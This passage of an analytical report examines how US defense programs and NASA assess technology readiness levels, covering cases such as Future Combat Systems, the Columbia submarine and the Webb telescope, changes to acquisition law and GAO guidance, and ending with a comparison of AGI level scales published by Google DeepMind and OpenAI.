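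These interviews are fairly good evidence of what managers believed, because the admission doesn't flatter them. They are weaker evidence of how often optimism causes an overrun, and Martin doesn't say how many of the 85 described it. Scott (2024), then acting inspector general, repeated the finding in *Advancing Scientific Discovery*. Scott added that independent boards reviewing two later missions, Psyche and Mars Sample Return, had also called for more realistic commitments. The boards' reviews corroborate the finding better than Scott's repetition of the 2012 report does.

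NASA has tried to control optimism by calculating the probability that a project will meet its budget and schedule, but managers can leave risks out of the calculation. For a lunar rover called VIPER, NASA left out the lander, which came from a company that had never landed on the Moon. NASA later postponed the launch by a year, partly to test the lander further, and the rover's development cost rose by $64 million. The Navy similarly left the reactor out of its assessment of the Columbia submarine.

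Agencies can also find it hard to back away from their own promises. Some participants in FCS complained to RAND that a "propaganda campaign" had got far ahead of the engineering. Once Army leaders had described the new brigades to Congress and the public, program officials found it hard to relax the requirements. The requirement that a C-130 be able to carry the vehicles never officially changed, even though their weight grew by at least half and they became too heavy for the plane to carry as planned.

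### Paying contractors for progress on paper

Contractors competing for work have an obvious motive to be optimistic, but there is less direct evidence that they act on it. The FCS contract is a clearer example of how an agency can reward optimism after a company has won. Boeing managed the program for the Army and could earn fees of up to 15 percent of its allowable costs. Part of this was an incentive fee, half of which was for "performance". But the Army judged performance by whether Boeing completed events such as design reviews, not by how well the equipment worked.

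The timing of the fees weakened the incentive further. GAO calculated that Boeing could earn more than 80 percent of its total fee by the 2011 critical design review, before the most demanding tests. The Army had chosen this schedule to encourage fast early progress. Boeing earned all of the fee available to it before the 2009 cancellation.

Boeing could also earn money by keeping the estimated cost of equipping a brigade below a series of falling targets, and it faced no penalty if the real cost turned out higher. RAND concluded that this arrangement would have encouraged optimistic estimates even if everyone acted in good faith, because someone preparing a complicated estimate can always look again at the items that seem too expensive.

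NASA's contract for the James Webb Space Telescope had a related weakness. If the telescope produced the expected science, NASA could pay the contractor fees it had earlier withheld for poor performance. The contractor therefore had less to lose from delays and overruns.

### Setting the date first

The Army set a deadline for FCS before it had a design. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, wanted the first unit in the field by the end of the decade, and Army officials and Boeing's staff told RAND they felt great pressure to meet that date. To meet it, the Army had to start development in 2003, whether or not the technology was ready.

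The Army nearly repeated the mistake with the Ground Combat Vehicle, which it began planning after the FCS cancellation. It wanted the first production vehicle within seven years, but in August 2010 an Army-convened review team estimated that a truly new vehicle would take 10 to 12. Engineers could moderately improve an existing vehicle in seven. According to GAO, the team also concluded that leftover FCS money was driving the program more than any proven need.

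In response to the review, the Army withdrew its request for proposals, relaxed many of the requirements and told companies to use mature technology, but it kept the seven-year schedule.

Early estimates can become deadlines even if nobody intends them to. In a 2020 study of its largest missions, NASA found that early cost and schedule figures were often very precise but not very accurate. People outside the projects then held on to those figures, which later constrained the engineers.

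### Who argues for stopping?

A program that is under way has contractors, managers and future users who want it to continue. Stopping it early mainly benefits taxpayers and projects that might have used the money instead, and they are less likely to be represented when the agency decides.

In 2006 Congress ordered a formal review of whether to continue, restructure or end FCS. The Army scheduled the review for 2009, by which time the program would have used more than 60 percent of its development money and schedule. Congress had also directed the Army to field one of the vehicles, a mobile cannon, ahead of the rest. The Army planned to start committing money to the cannon in 2008, even though GAO warned that soldiers couldn't deploy the early versions without significant modifications.

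Even after the cancellation, the Army paid contractors more than $912 million between March and December 2010 to develop the second batch of FCS equipment, which it then abandoned.

When a NASA mission runs over budget or behind schedule, other missions often lose money or are delayed. In fiscal year 2012, the agency moved $156 million from other science projects and accounts to the Webb telescope. Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, launched a year late, and its problems led NASA to postpone a Venus mission by at least three years.

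Griffin exaggerated when he said that agencies can hardly ever cancel a mission. NASA has cancelled a few projects over poor cost and schedule performance, and the Pentagon eventually cancelled FCS, though only after spending $18 billion. None of this evidence includes a count of programs that agencies stopped early, so it can't show how rare that is.

The Pentagon's inspector general has also found that the Defense Department sometimes failed to carry out critical tests in a relevant environment and sometimes let programs enter production before they had met their performance requirements. These findings come from DoD OIG (2025), which summarizes 16 of the office's reports on acquisition, issued between April 2020 and August 2025. The closest case to a weak readiness assessment is the refueling boom on the KC-46A tanker aircraft, which the office uses to warn against entering production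 without rechecking technology that has changed.

The summary supports the general point about inadequate testing, but it can't show how often programs skipped a readiness assessment or did one badly. None of the 16 titles mentions an assessment, and the summary doesn't count the reports that criticized one.

### When is the risk worth taking?

Sometimes an agency is right to start early. If an enemy has a new weapon, a defense that arrives two years sooner may be worth a substantial chance of wasting money. This is part of the reasoning behind the middle tier of acquisition.

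The Army made a version of this argument for FCS. According to a 2006 GAO report, Army leaders considered the risks manageable and started early partly to change the Army's culture. Overall, RAND judged that the Army's intent was "largely correct" but that the execution "faced far too many challenges". RAND was working for the Army, but most of its history of FCS is critical, so its approval of the intent doesn't seem meant to please the client.

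Suppose an agency is deciding whether to start a program now or wait two years for the technology to mature. Each year of earlier use is worth $400 million, and the engineering team costs $300 million a year.

- If the agency starts now and the technology matures on time, users get the system two years sooner, a gain of $800 million.
- If the technology is two years late, the team spends that time waiting and users get the system no sooner, a loss of $600 million.

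Starting now is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 43 percent. On average, the agency gains $380 million if the chance is 70 percent and loses $180 million if it is 30 percent.

An agency can reasonably accept a low TRL, but it needs an honest estimate of the odds that the technology will mature. If managers believe the chance is 70 percent when it is 30 percent, they will mistake a bad bet for a good one. GAO's assessment guide attributes delays and extra costs in many programs to this kind of optimism.

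The agency also needs to be able to stop a failing program. If it would reliably pause the program after one wasted year, the loss from failure would fall to $300 million, and starting would make sense even with a 27 percent chance of success. Incentives to keep a failing program going increase the potential loss, which makes the program less worth starting.

In response to the case for speed, GAO argues that agencies should mature risky technology separately, before a large program depends on it. It criticized the Army for organizing the huge Future Combat Systems program around a timetable for discovery. Discovery is unpredictable, so GAO didn't fault the Army for the technologies' slow progress.

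While the Army was planning FCS, it also bought the Stryker, a wheeled armored vehicle based on an existing Canadian design. A Stryker brigade deployed to Iraq in late 2003, about three years after the Army signed the contract. The Stryker's success shows that the Army could meet some of its urgent need for lighter forces without waiting for new technology. But the Stryker was much less ambitious than FCS, so it doesn't show that the Army could have built the FCS brigades more cautiously.

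NASA's record is the best argument for ambition. The Webb telescope launched about seven years late and cost roughly twice its original life-cycle estimate of $5 billion, but few astronomers would now choose to be without it. The agency also landed a rover on Mars by lowering it from a rocket-powered platform, which a more cautious organization might never have tried. But these successes don't show that NASA had to underestimate the cost. Given an honest estimate, Congress might still have funded Webb, or it might have chosen several smaller missions.

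A fallback makes an early start safer only if it preserves the program's purpose. The Navy had such a fallback for most of the Columbia's Stern Area System. The Army planned to use heavier armor if its lightweight armor failed, but its vehicles were already too heavy for the plane that was supposed to carry them.

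## What do the rules and assessment guides require?

For most of the past two decades, a major US weapon program could not start development until a senior official had certified that its technology worked in a relevant environment. Congress replaced that rule in December 2024, and the official now has to confirm only that this question was considered in the decision to start development. The more detailed safeguards, including those on who picks the critical technologies and how experts check the evidence, are in guides that programs mostly don't have to follow.

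### The law before Milestone B

The rule is now section 4252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress has amended it many times, but four dates matter most for technology:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Congress requires a certification before Milestone B |
| 2009 | The official must base the certification on an independent review by the Pentagon's director of research and engineering |
| 2016 | An "independent technical risk assessment", which also covers manufacturing, replaces the director's review |
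| 2024 | The certification becomes a list of factors to consider, and the waiver disappears |

Before 2009, the law didn't tell the official whose judgment to rely on, so in principle the program could have supplied all the evidence.

An official could waive the certification if insisting on it would hinder the department's ability to meet critical national security objectives, but had to give Congress the reasons in writing within 30 days. The official couldn't delegate the certification or the waiver. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009) says that officials expected to grant waivers only in extraordinary circumstances. That year, Congress also required every budget request for a waived program to state prominently that the program hadn't met the requirements.

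The certification was still in force in January 2024, according to the legal website FindLaw. In December 2024, Congress removed it along with the waiver, the budget notice and the ban on delegation. A program now gets Milestone B approval once the official "confirms the following factors were considered". One factor is that the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". The notes to the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* show that in December 2025 Congress removed a different factor, about military requirements, but kept the technology factor.

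The new wording seems very unlikely to mean that unproven technology still blocks approval. That reading would make the law stricter than before, with no exceptions, when Congress was loosening most of the other requirements. But the wording is awkward because it lists the demonstration as a fact, and a lawyer could argue that an official can't consider a demonstration that never happened.

Before the change, the department needed a waiver in 2017 for the Columbia submarine's Stern Area System and had to explain it to Congress. Today the official would send Congress a written record within 15 days of the approval, stating that the decision took the required factors into account. The record wouldn't have to mention the Stern Area System. Congressional committees could ask for the reasoning and the underlying documents, but they might not learn about the issue from the record.

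The law still requires an independent technical risk assessment. Under section 4272 of the U.S. Code, *Independent technical risk assessments*, the Secretary of Defense must conduct or approve one before Milestone B and again before production. Each assessment must identify any critical technology that hasn't worked in a relevant environment. The section's wording was unchanged in August 2026.

This assessment can expose a problem but can't stop a program. In 2024, Congress also dropped an earlier round of it, held before Milestone A, the decision that starts work on maturing the technology. Programs had the most time to act on a warning at that stage.

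### Who picks the technologies, and who checks?

The Department of Defense revised its first handbook in 2005, 2009 and 2011, replaced it with a guidebook in 2023, and updated that guidebook in February 2025. GAO's criticism influenced these guides early on. The 2005 revision included an appendix on GAO's reports and the department's response to them.

Between 2009 and 2023, control over the assessment moved toward the program manager:

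| Task | 2009 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the list of critical technologies | Program manager | Program manager |
| Choose the experts | The military service's science and technology executive nominates them, and a Pentagon research office agrees | Program manager, with superiors' approval |
| Settle the list | The Pentagon research office | Senior officials in the service approve it, and the Pentagon's research chief can recommend changes |
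| Assess the technologies | Independent experts | Independent experts |
| Prepare the report | The experts write or oversee the main findings | Program manager, including the experts' findings |

The 2009 process gave people outside the program considerable power over the assessment. The experts could add technologies that the program manager had left out, and the Pentagon research office could ask for a revision or do its own assessment. Team members couldn't work for the program, and the department wanted a mix of people from the service, other agencies and outside organizations such as universities. If several companies were competing for a contract, the team had to assess every proposal. For the largest programs, the process typically took a year or more, which may be one reason the department later simplified it.

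The shift toward the program manager probably came with the 2011 guidance. By 2015, when the Navy assessed Columbia, the Pentagon's research office could only recommend additions to the list.

The Department of Defense has also changed what it counts as a critical technology. Assessors had been confused about whether some items were "technology" or just "engineering". In 2009 the department tried to settle this by including any technology that the system depends on and that poses a major technological risk, even if it isn't new. But the 2011 guidance revived the confusion by telling programs to leave out engineering and integration risk. The department later cited that guidance to defend Columbia's short list of critical technologies.

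In 2023 the Department of Defense returned to the 2009 definition almost word for word, and kept it in 2025. The 2025 edition still appears to be in use, since MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, links to it in its *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026). MITRE also offers separate scales for whether a project has a funded requirement and whether troops are willing and able to adopt the result.

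The guides have also become less binding. In 2009, every acquisition program needed a formal assessment at Milestone B and again before production, and the department expected its largest programs to follow the deskbook as a condition of certification. The 2023 guidebook is explicitly not mandatory.

A separate department instruction exempts a program from writing a readiness assessment report if it has had an independent technical risk assessment. The law requires that risk assessment for every major program, so the report is effectively optional for the most expensive weapons. These programs must still assess and document how mature their critical technologies are, but auditors may have to gather the evidence from several documents.

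### GAO's five steps

GAO can't order an agency to follow its guide, but it uses the guide to tell agencies what standards its auditors may apply. GAO started work on it in 2013 and consulted more than 180 experts. It published a six-step draft in August 2016, reviewed more than 400 comments, and issued a five-step final version in January 2020. GAO noted in the draft that some agencies had played down readiness assessments or questioned their value, and it hoped to revive the assessments.

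The final version has these steps:

1. Prepare a plan and choose the team. The plan fixes the definitions, schedule and budget, and explains how the team will handle disagreement. If the program can't find fully independent experts, a separate board can review the team's work.
2. Identify the critical technologies. The program manager drafts a list, and the team confirms or changes it. The team records its reasons for leaving technologies out as well as for including them, and revisits the list when the design changes.
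3. Assess each technology. The team agrees with the program manager on what evidence each level requires, then verifies the test hardware and the results.
4. Prepare the report. Managers check the facts and respond in writing to the ratings, and the report includes any dissent.
5. Use the findings. If a technology is immature, the program might choose a backup or write a technology maturation plan, which sets out the steps and effort needed to reach a higher level. It should also update its cost and schedule estimates.

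GAO then asks whether the assessment was credible, objective, reliable and useful. The Department of Defense adopted the same four tests in 2023:

- A credible assessment reflects what the system has to do, where it will operate and how its parts affect one another. Columbia's assessment would have trouble here even if both of its ratings were right, because it left out the electric drive.
- An objective assessment relies on trustworthy evidence and is free from bias and outside pressure.
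- A reliable assessment follows a documented process that another team could repeat.
- A useful assessment has enough detail for managers to act on, and they receive it before they have to decide. The Space Development Agency's single rating for each satellite would fail on detail.

An assessment could pass all four tests and still change nothing, because officials can ignore a clear warning, as they did with Future Combat Systems.

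### When is a self-assessment enough?

GAO's guidance depends on what the assessment is for. If officials are about to commit money to the next phase, they need what GAO calls a comprehensive assessment, in which an independent team follows the full set of practices. Developers and program managers can assess their own technology to track progress, look for risks or decide whether they need a comprehensive assessment before an upcoming decision.

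Some experts GAO consulted worried that the full process would make routine checks so slow and expensive that managers would stop doing them. GAO therefore lets managers adapt the practices for self-assessments. This makes sense because an engineer who checks a sensor every month will probably notice a problem long before an outside team arrives. The engineer also has less reason to exaggerate if only colleagues will see the rating.

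Builders have a reason to overstate a rating once it appears in a funding request. Suppose the builders of the wildfire sensor rate it TRL 6 for their own planning, then use the same rating to ask for $500 million. An official should now want someone else to check the evidence, because the builders would lose money if they admitted that the sensor was only at TRL 5.

By this standard, the Space Development Agency could rate its own satellites, but it was wrong to award billions of dollars in contracts without a formal assessment to compare those ratings with.

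In 2009, the department reserved the term "technology readiness assessment" for the formal review and stated that there was no such thing as an informal one. GAO uses the term more broadly, so a reader who learns that a program has had an assessment still has to find out who did it.

Even a comprehensive assessment is only partly independent, because the experts may work elsewhere in the same agency and share its hopes for the technology.

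### What NASA's guide adds

NASA's 2020 best practices guide (SP-20205003605) includes a process for judging the risk of moving a technology to a higher level. This helps fill a gap in the TRL scale, which doesn't measure how hard the remaining work will be.

NASA's guide covers whole systems, subsystems and assemblies, but leaves software to the agency's software engineering rules. The Department of Defense does rate software, and it calls AI and machine learning a "rich source" of new technologies that are often critical.

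An appendix to the NASA guide describes the assessment processes at three NASA centers: Goddard, Ames and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. These examples should help a new team get started. But NASA wrote the guide partly because ratings varied between centers, and one required process might reduce that variation more than examples of different processes would.

### TRL 6 or TRL 7?

GAO and the Department of Defense both want technology to reach TRL 7 before production, but they disagree about when. GAO wants TRL 7 by Milestone B, the start of development. The department accepts TRL 6 at Milestone B and expects TRL 7 by Milestone C, when the first production is approved.

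GAO's main reason is that Milestone B commits a program to a large and expensive engineering effort. If a test in the operational environment then reveals a problem, the program may have to redesign other parts while it pays its workforce. The experts who helped with GAO's guide had found that many managers promise advanced technology on a tight budget without evidence that it will work in real use. The department acknowledges part of this risk, warning in its 2023 guidebook that unexpected failures after TRL 6 can cause delays and extra costs.

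Katz's comparison of the two standards also leans toward GAO, although programs that reach TRL 7 early may simply be easier.

The department can reply that the law has never required more than demonstration in a relevant environment, and that part of the purpose of development is to get technology from TRL 6 to TRL 7. TRL 7 also requires a prototype of the planned system, which may not exist before development starts. This is a serious problem for ships, because a full prototype is slow and expensive to build.

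The right answer depends on the technology, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a design flaw costs $300 million more to fix if engineers find it after development starts.

- If an operational test costs $40 million, it is worth doing early when the chance of catching such a flaw is above 13 percent.
- If the test needs a rocket launch and costs $200 million, the chance has to be above 67 percent.

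GAO already makes some allowance for this, with its lower threshold for satellites and its willingness to accept land tests for Columbia.

The Department of Energy has chosen a threshold closer to GAO's. *Technology Readiness Assessment*, from the department's Berkeley Lab, lists minimum levels for the department's projects of TRL 4 at Critical Decision 1, which selects an approach, and TRL 7 at Critical Decision 2, which sets the project's cost and schedule. An agency can therefore ask for TRL 7 fairly early, although research facilities face different conditions from weapons.

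GAO's threshold seems the better default, with exceptions for technologies that are very expensive to test in real use. The department's case for TRL 6 was also stronger when TRL 6 was a firm minimum. Since the 2024 change, an official can apparently approve a major program whose technology hasn't reached TRL 6.

### Which provision covers which failure?

At least one provision covers each type of failure described so far, but most of these provisions are only advice. The two legal requirements in the table apply to major programs but not to the middle tier, which includes the Space Development Agency's tracking satellites.

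| Failure | Provision meant to prevent it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| A program repeats its contractors' ratings without checking them | Independent experts verify the test hardware and results (GAO) | Advice |
| A program treats a modified product as already proven | The program manager asks whether each technology has changed or will face a new environment (GAO) | Advice |
| One rating hides a weak part or a weak contractor | The team defines critical technologies at a level it can test (GAO), and the manager lists them separately for each competing design (Department of Defense) | Advice |
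| A program lowers a demonstration's goal and then claims success | The team and the manager agree beforehand on what evidence each level requires (GAO) | Advice |
| A program leaves a risky technology off its list | Experts review the list and record the reasons for omissions (GAO) | Advice |
| | An independent risk assessment identifies critical technologies that haven't worked in a relevant environment (U.S. Code) | Law |
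| Assessors give the same technology different levels | The plan fixes the definitions, and the report includes dissent (GAO) | Advice |
| An agency goes ahead with technology it knows is immature | The official confirms that the decision took technology maturity into account (U.S. Code) | Law |
| | The program writes a plan to mature the technology (GAO) | Advice |

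## Have the rules and guides reduced the failures?

NASA's major projects are much more likely now than in 2010 to have mature technology before detailed design begins, but most of the improvement came before GAO and NASA published their current guides. For ordinary weapon programs, GAO's figures don't show whether the 2006 and 2009 laws made a difference. Those laws don't cover middle-tier programs, many of which have started with immature technology and made little progress maturing it.

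### NASA's early improvement

GAO published its first review of NASA's major projects, those costing more than $250 million, in March 2009. Its reviews check whether each project has brought its technologies to TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, when NASA decides whether the basic design is good enough for engineers to start on the details. In 2014, GAO reported that 63 percent of projects had met this standard, up from 29 percent in 2010. The share rose further by 2016 and then stayed roughly level:

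| Year of GAO's review | Projects that met the standard | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Not given | 29% |
| 2014 | Not given | 63% |
| 2016 | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| 2020 | 12 of 17 | 71% |
| 2023 | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| 2024 | 9 of 11 | 82% |

The dip in 2020 means little, because two more successes that year would have erased it.

The current guides came too late to explain the rise. GAO published the first draft of its guide in August 2016, and NASA published its best practices guide in 2020. Other NASA guidance on technical maturity, issued by 2014, may have helped. GAO's annual reviews may have helped too, since a manager who expects an auditor to ask about TRLs every year has a reason to raise them. But a manager can raise a TRL by testing the technology or by rating it more generously, and the projects supply their own ratings. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) attributes that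 year's figure to the projects' own assessments.

### Easier projects and shorter lists

Projects may also have met the standard more often because they needed less new technology. The 2016 edition of GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* reports that the average number of critical technologies per project had fallen from 4.9 in 2009 to 2.3. The Herschel space telescope alone had 25, and without it the 2009 average would have been about 3. But the number of projects with at least three critical technologies also fell, from seven of 12 to three of 12, and Herschel was only one of the seven.

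NASA officials suggested that competition was making projects less ambitious. Teams that compete for a mission may avoid new technology because it makes their proposals look risky. In 2016, the four competed science missions in development had a total of six critical technologies, while the four that NASA had assigned directly to its centers had 21. Two large missions, including the Webb telescope, accounted for most of the 21. Some officials worried that pressure to stay on budget would drive out ambitious projects.

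Lower ambition probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. In a 2017 summary that SpaceRef reposted, GAO found that NASA had generally kept its gains even as its newest projects took on more new technology.

But a shorter list of critical technologies doesn't always mean a simpler spacecraft. The 2020 edition of GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* put the average at 2.1 and warned that subjective decisions about what to list might explain part of the decline. The Psyche asteroid mission reported no critical technologies that year, then missed its 2022 launch window because of incomplete flight software and testing problems.

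The choice of projects to count also affects the result. In the 2023 edition of GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects*, 22 projects had passed the preliminary design review, but GAO left 11 of them out of its calculation:

- Four were technology demonstrations, which didn't intend to mature their technology by that point.
- Six reported no critical technologies.
- One was the first version of the Human Landing System, which is supposed to put astronauts on the Moon. The contractor doesn't give NASA information about its critical technologies or their TRLs. Officials said they had other ways to follow its progress, including an extra design review.

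If the six projects really had no critical technologies, counting them as successes would raise the share from 82 percent to 88 percent (15 of 17). If all six had immature technologies that nobody had listed, the share would fall to 53 percent (9 of 17). The true share is probably much closer to the higher figure, but the result depends heavily on whether the lists of critical technologies are complete.

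GAO has also narrowed what it counts. Its 2016 and 2020 figures included "heritage" technologies, which earlier missions had used, while its 2023 and 2024 figures cover only critical technologies. Heritage technologies can still fail. The Earth-observing satellite Soil Moisture Active Passive had not matured any of its heritage technologies by its preliminary design review, and its radar failed soon after it began operating in space. The newer figures would include a radar like that only if the project had listed it as critical.

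### What happened to the two that missed?

The same two projects fell short in 2023 and 2024. The Roman Space Telescope matured the last of its nine critical technologies in 2022, more than two years after its preliminary design review. The power and propulsion module for Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, also had nine critical technologies, and none was mature at the module's review in November 2021. The module depended on a new electric thruster for which NASA had no backup.

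NASA's engineering policy calls for TRL 6 by this review, but the module's case shows that the policy doesn't reliably stop a project. NASA paused work on Gateway in early 2026, but as part of a wider change in its Moon plans, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026). Roman has done better than its late start might suggest. In 2024 the project team expected to exceed the original development budget by about 12 percent, and in January 2026 it submitted estimates below its latest approved plan.

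It's harder to tell whether the higher TRLs led to better results across the agency. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that 30 of 53 major projects since 2009 kept their cost growth below 15 percent, but the summary doesn't separate the projects that started with mature technology from the rest. Yearly totals can also mislead. NASA's combined cost overrun fell from $7.6 billion in 2023 to $4.4 billion in 2024, mainly because the Space Launch System rocket and its ground equipment finished development and dropped out of the total.

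Technology maturity was no longer a main topic in GAO's 2025 and 2026 reviews, although GAO still asks projects about it, so the latest figure in the series is from 2024. Since then NASA has lost about 4,000 civil servants, nearly 22 percent of its workforce, and 25 of its 36 major projects have reported effects from the cuts. The series ended too early to show whether those losses affected technology maturity.

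### Weapon programs under the laws

A good test of the 2006 and 2009 laws would compare how mature weapon programs were at Milestone B before and after Congress passed them. In GAO's 2006 and 2007 reviews, only 10 to 16 percent of programs had started mature. These can serve as the "before" figures, since most of the programs must have started before the certification existed.

GAO's 2026 review doesn't provide the second half, because its scorecards for major programs that aren't yet well into production have no entry for TRLs at Milestone B. They cover practices such as collecting user feedback and building digital models.

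Even a complete series of GAO's figures could understate the effect of the laws, because GAO's standard is usually one level higher than the one required for certification. If every program had raised its technologies from TRL 4 to TRL 6 and stopped there, the laws would have worked as Congress intended, but almost none of the programs would have met GAO's standard.

The 2026 review shows that major programs remain slow. The 43 programs that had already delivered a first usable capability took an average of 11 years from program start. Another 17 that hadn't yet delivered one expected to take more than 12 years. This is weak evidence against the laws because slow programs stay in the unfinished group longer, which raises its average, and the figures for programs that began in the middle tier include their years there.

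Delays also have causes that a readiness rule can't remove. The Air Force is fitting B-52 bombers with a radar that some fighters already use, and program officials consider its design mature. But the estimated cost per aircraft rose by more than 15 percent, enough to require a report to Congress, and production is due to start nearly 31 months late. Officials blamed long waits for radars, late laboratory equipment and underestimating how complicated the installation kits would be. The Navy cut its planned Constellation-class frigates from 20 to two after years of design changes.

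The best evidence that the laws had some effect comes from individual decisions. For example, the department had to explain to Congress its waiver for the Columbia submarine's Stern Area System. But the certification didn't cover the submarine's electric drive, which was missing from the Navy's list.

### The middle tier

Middle-tier programs are exempt from the Milestone B certification, and Department of Defense policy doesn't make up for that exemption. Under the policy, the route is for technology mature enough to prototype or field within five years, not for programs that mainly develop technology. But the policy also allows programs to use the route to mature a capability faster, and it doesn't set a minimum TRL.

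Of 40 middle-tier programs, 18 started with immature technology, some of it at only TRL 3 or 4. Eight programs were still using the middle-tier route when GAO wrote its 2026 review, and seven of them still had immature technology. GAO reviewed 23 current middle-tier programs in total, so the eight are presumably those that started with immature technology and hadn't yet finished.

A five-year program may plan to mature its technology along the way, so immature technology at the halfway point isn't necessarily a failure, and the results at the end are more informative. In 2025, GAO looked at seven completed middle-tier efforts that had started with low-maturity technology. None was ready for production or fielding when it ended.

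The F-15EX fighter did much better. All of its critical technologies were at TRL 7 or higher when it entered the middle tier, and it moved to full-rate production within five years. GAO uses it as an example of what mature technology makes possible, but it was also an easier project. It is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, and it used the part of the middle tier meant for fielding systems quickly. Most of the programs GAO compares it with were still building prototypes of new systems. Maturity probably helped, but it's impossible to tell how much from one program.

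About 45 percent of middle-tier programs started with immature technologies, compared with 84 to 90 percent of the major programs in GAO's 2006 and 2007 reviews, even though the laws don't apply to the middle tier. This difference doesn't mean that exempting programs made them more careful, because the middle tier is supposed to attract programs with more mature technology, and some of its programs had no list of critical technologies when they started. GAO also describes the 18 immature middle-tier programs as having "multiple" immature technologies, whereas in the earlier reviews a program counted as immature if it had even one.

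### When programs choose their route

A program that would struggle to pass Milestone B can try to start in the middle tier, which could make the laws look more effective than they are. Suppose five of ten new programs have mature technology. If all ten take the traditional route, 50 percent of the programs on that route start with mature technology. If three of the immature programs go to the middle tier instead, the share on the traditional route rises to 71 percent (five of seven), even though no program's technology has improved.

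There is some evidence that the middle tier attracts immature technology. GAO concluded that the department had largely used it to develop immature technologies for very expensive programs, which had no other good way to mature them. Managers may have had other reasons for choosing the route than avoiding the certification, since it also offers faster approval and requires fewer documents, which would appeal to a program with mature technology too.

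A better test of the laws would follow both routes together and use outside ratings of similar programs. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to credit the laws with exposing a few weaknesses, but not with a general improvement in maturity. NASA's improvement is better documented, and some of it is probably real, but it isn't clear how much came from the agency's policies and how much from GAO's attention or less ambitious missions.

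### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense is now changing its rules again, mainly to make programs faster. An executive order in April 2025 directed it to reform its acquisition process, emphasizing speed and flexibility. In November 2025, the department published its Acquisition Transformation Strategy, which aims to field technology faster than the country's adversaries can. In December, Congress passed a law requiring the acquisition system to provide forces with what they need "expeditiously".

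The strategy calls for more checking in some places and less in others. It says that a readiness assessment should contribute to every program's risk management and that middle-tier programs should have plans for maturing their technology. But it also suggests that assessments of rapid prototypes could cover only integration.

In July 2026, GAO recommended that policies for fast, middle-tier programs require them to start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The department agreed. If it fully carries out the recommendation, these programs will have a stricter maturity rule than those on the traditional route, where since December 2024 the law has required officials only to confirm that they considered the technology's maturity.

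The department's agreement is a weak sign that this will happen. GAO says that since 2022 the department has accepted many of its recommendations on faster development but hasn't fully implemented them. The department would also need somewhere else to mature the technology. Under a January 2026 memorandum, the department's chief technology officer is to reorganize its innovation offices so that new technology reaches the forces faster. The reorganization could help, but only if those offices get the money and test facilities that programs now provide.

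### Does speed justify lighter checks?

Supporters of lighter checks can point to urgent threats. They can also argue that a strict TRL 7 rule could add years of testing before development starts and encourage programs to choose old technology, as some NASA officials feared was happening in competed missions.

GAO replies that programs can move fast without relying on immature technology. The successful companies it studied leave an unfinished technology out of the first version of a product and add it later. But 14 of the 23 middle-tier programs that GAO reviewed in 2026 didn't plan to develop a basic first version.

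So far, the middle tier's record doesn't show that starting with immature technology saves time. The seven completed efforts that GAO examined in 2025 still needed more work before production. They might have taken longer on the traditional route, so this doesn't prove that the middle tier slowed them down.

A program can also save time by cutting paperwork without lowering the standard of evidence. A small independent team could check the two or three riskiest technologies in a few weeks, and officials could still decide to start at TRL 5 if the need was urgent. They would then know which technologies might delay the program and could pay for a backup.

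Air Force officials say their plan to replace the B-52's aging engines balances risk against the need to deliver quickly, with extensive laboratory tests and 18 months of flight testing before work begins on the first production aircraft. The program started in the middle tier and moved to the traditional route in December 2023. Tests of the design then showed that air was flowing unevenly into the engines, so engineers had to redesign the inlets. That problem, funding limits and a slow choice of engine all contributed to the delays. The Air Force now expects its first usable capability 14 years after the program entered the middle tier.

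## What have AI developers claimed about AGI levels, and who checked?

NASA and the Department of Defense define TRLs for the programs they pay for. No comparable body defines levels for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, so developers have written their own scales and mostly rate themselves. But their biggest claims of 2026 didn't use those scales. In September OpenAI said it had reached a research goal, and in November Anthropic said it had met a safety threshold. Outside evaluators examined some of the evidence behind Anthropic's claim, but the company kept them from publishing most of what they found informative.

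### Two scales

Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris published a scale called "Levels of AGI" in 2023. OpenAI showed employees its own scale in July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later.

| Level | Google DeepMind: how well the system performs | OpenAI: what the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | (no such level) |
| 1 | Emerging: about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Chatbots: hold a conversation |
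| 2 | Competent: at least as well as the median skilled adult | Reasoners: solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Expert: better than 90% of skilled adults | Agents: take actions |
| 4 | Virtuoso: better than 99% of skilled adults | Innovators: help with invention |
| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Organizations: do the work of an organization |

The rows don't correspond, so a Level 3 system on one scale needn't be at Level 3 on the other.

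Google DeepMind's scale also classifies systems as narrow or general. The version of its table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the chess computer Deep Blue as a Level 4 narrow system and indicates that no general system had reached that level. The scale compares systems with people who have the relevant skill, so a translation system is compared with people who can translate.

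To prove that its system has reached a level, a developer would have to compare it with skilled people on a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to use and how many of them a system must master. Suppose a system beats 90 percent of skilled adults on seven tasks out of ten but only 40 percent of them on the other three. It is at Level 3 if it has to meet the standard on only a majority of tasks, but at Level 1 if it has to meet it on all ten.

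In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers called the levels a first step and acknowledged that a lack of empirical grounding made it hard for researchers to communicate progress. They proposed measuring AGI systems against a list of the human mental abilities that such a system should match.

OpenAI's scale is less demanding because its five levels, listed in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), have only short descriptions, with no tests or pass marks. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said a Level 2 system solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and a Level 3 system can spend several days acting for a user. The company put itself at Level 1 and said it was approaching Level 2.

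An AI system also may not reach the levels in order. An agent could work on routine office tasks for several days, as Level 3 requires, and still fail at problems that a person with a doctorate can solve. OpenAI's descriptions don't make clear which level that agent has reached.

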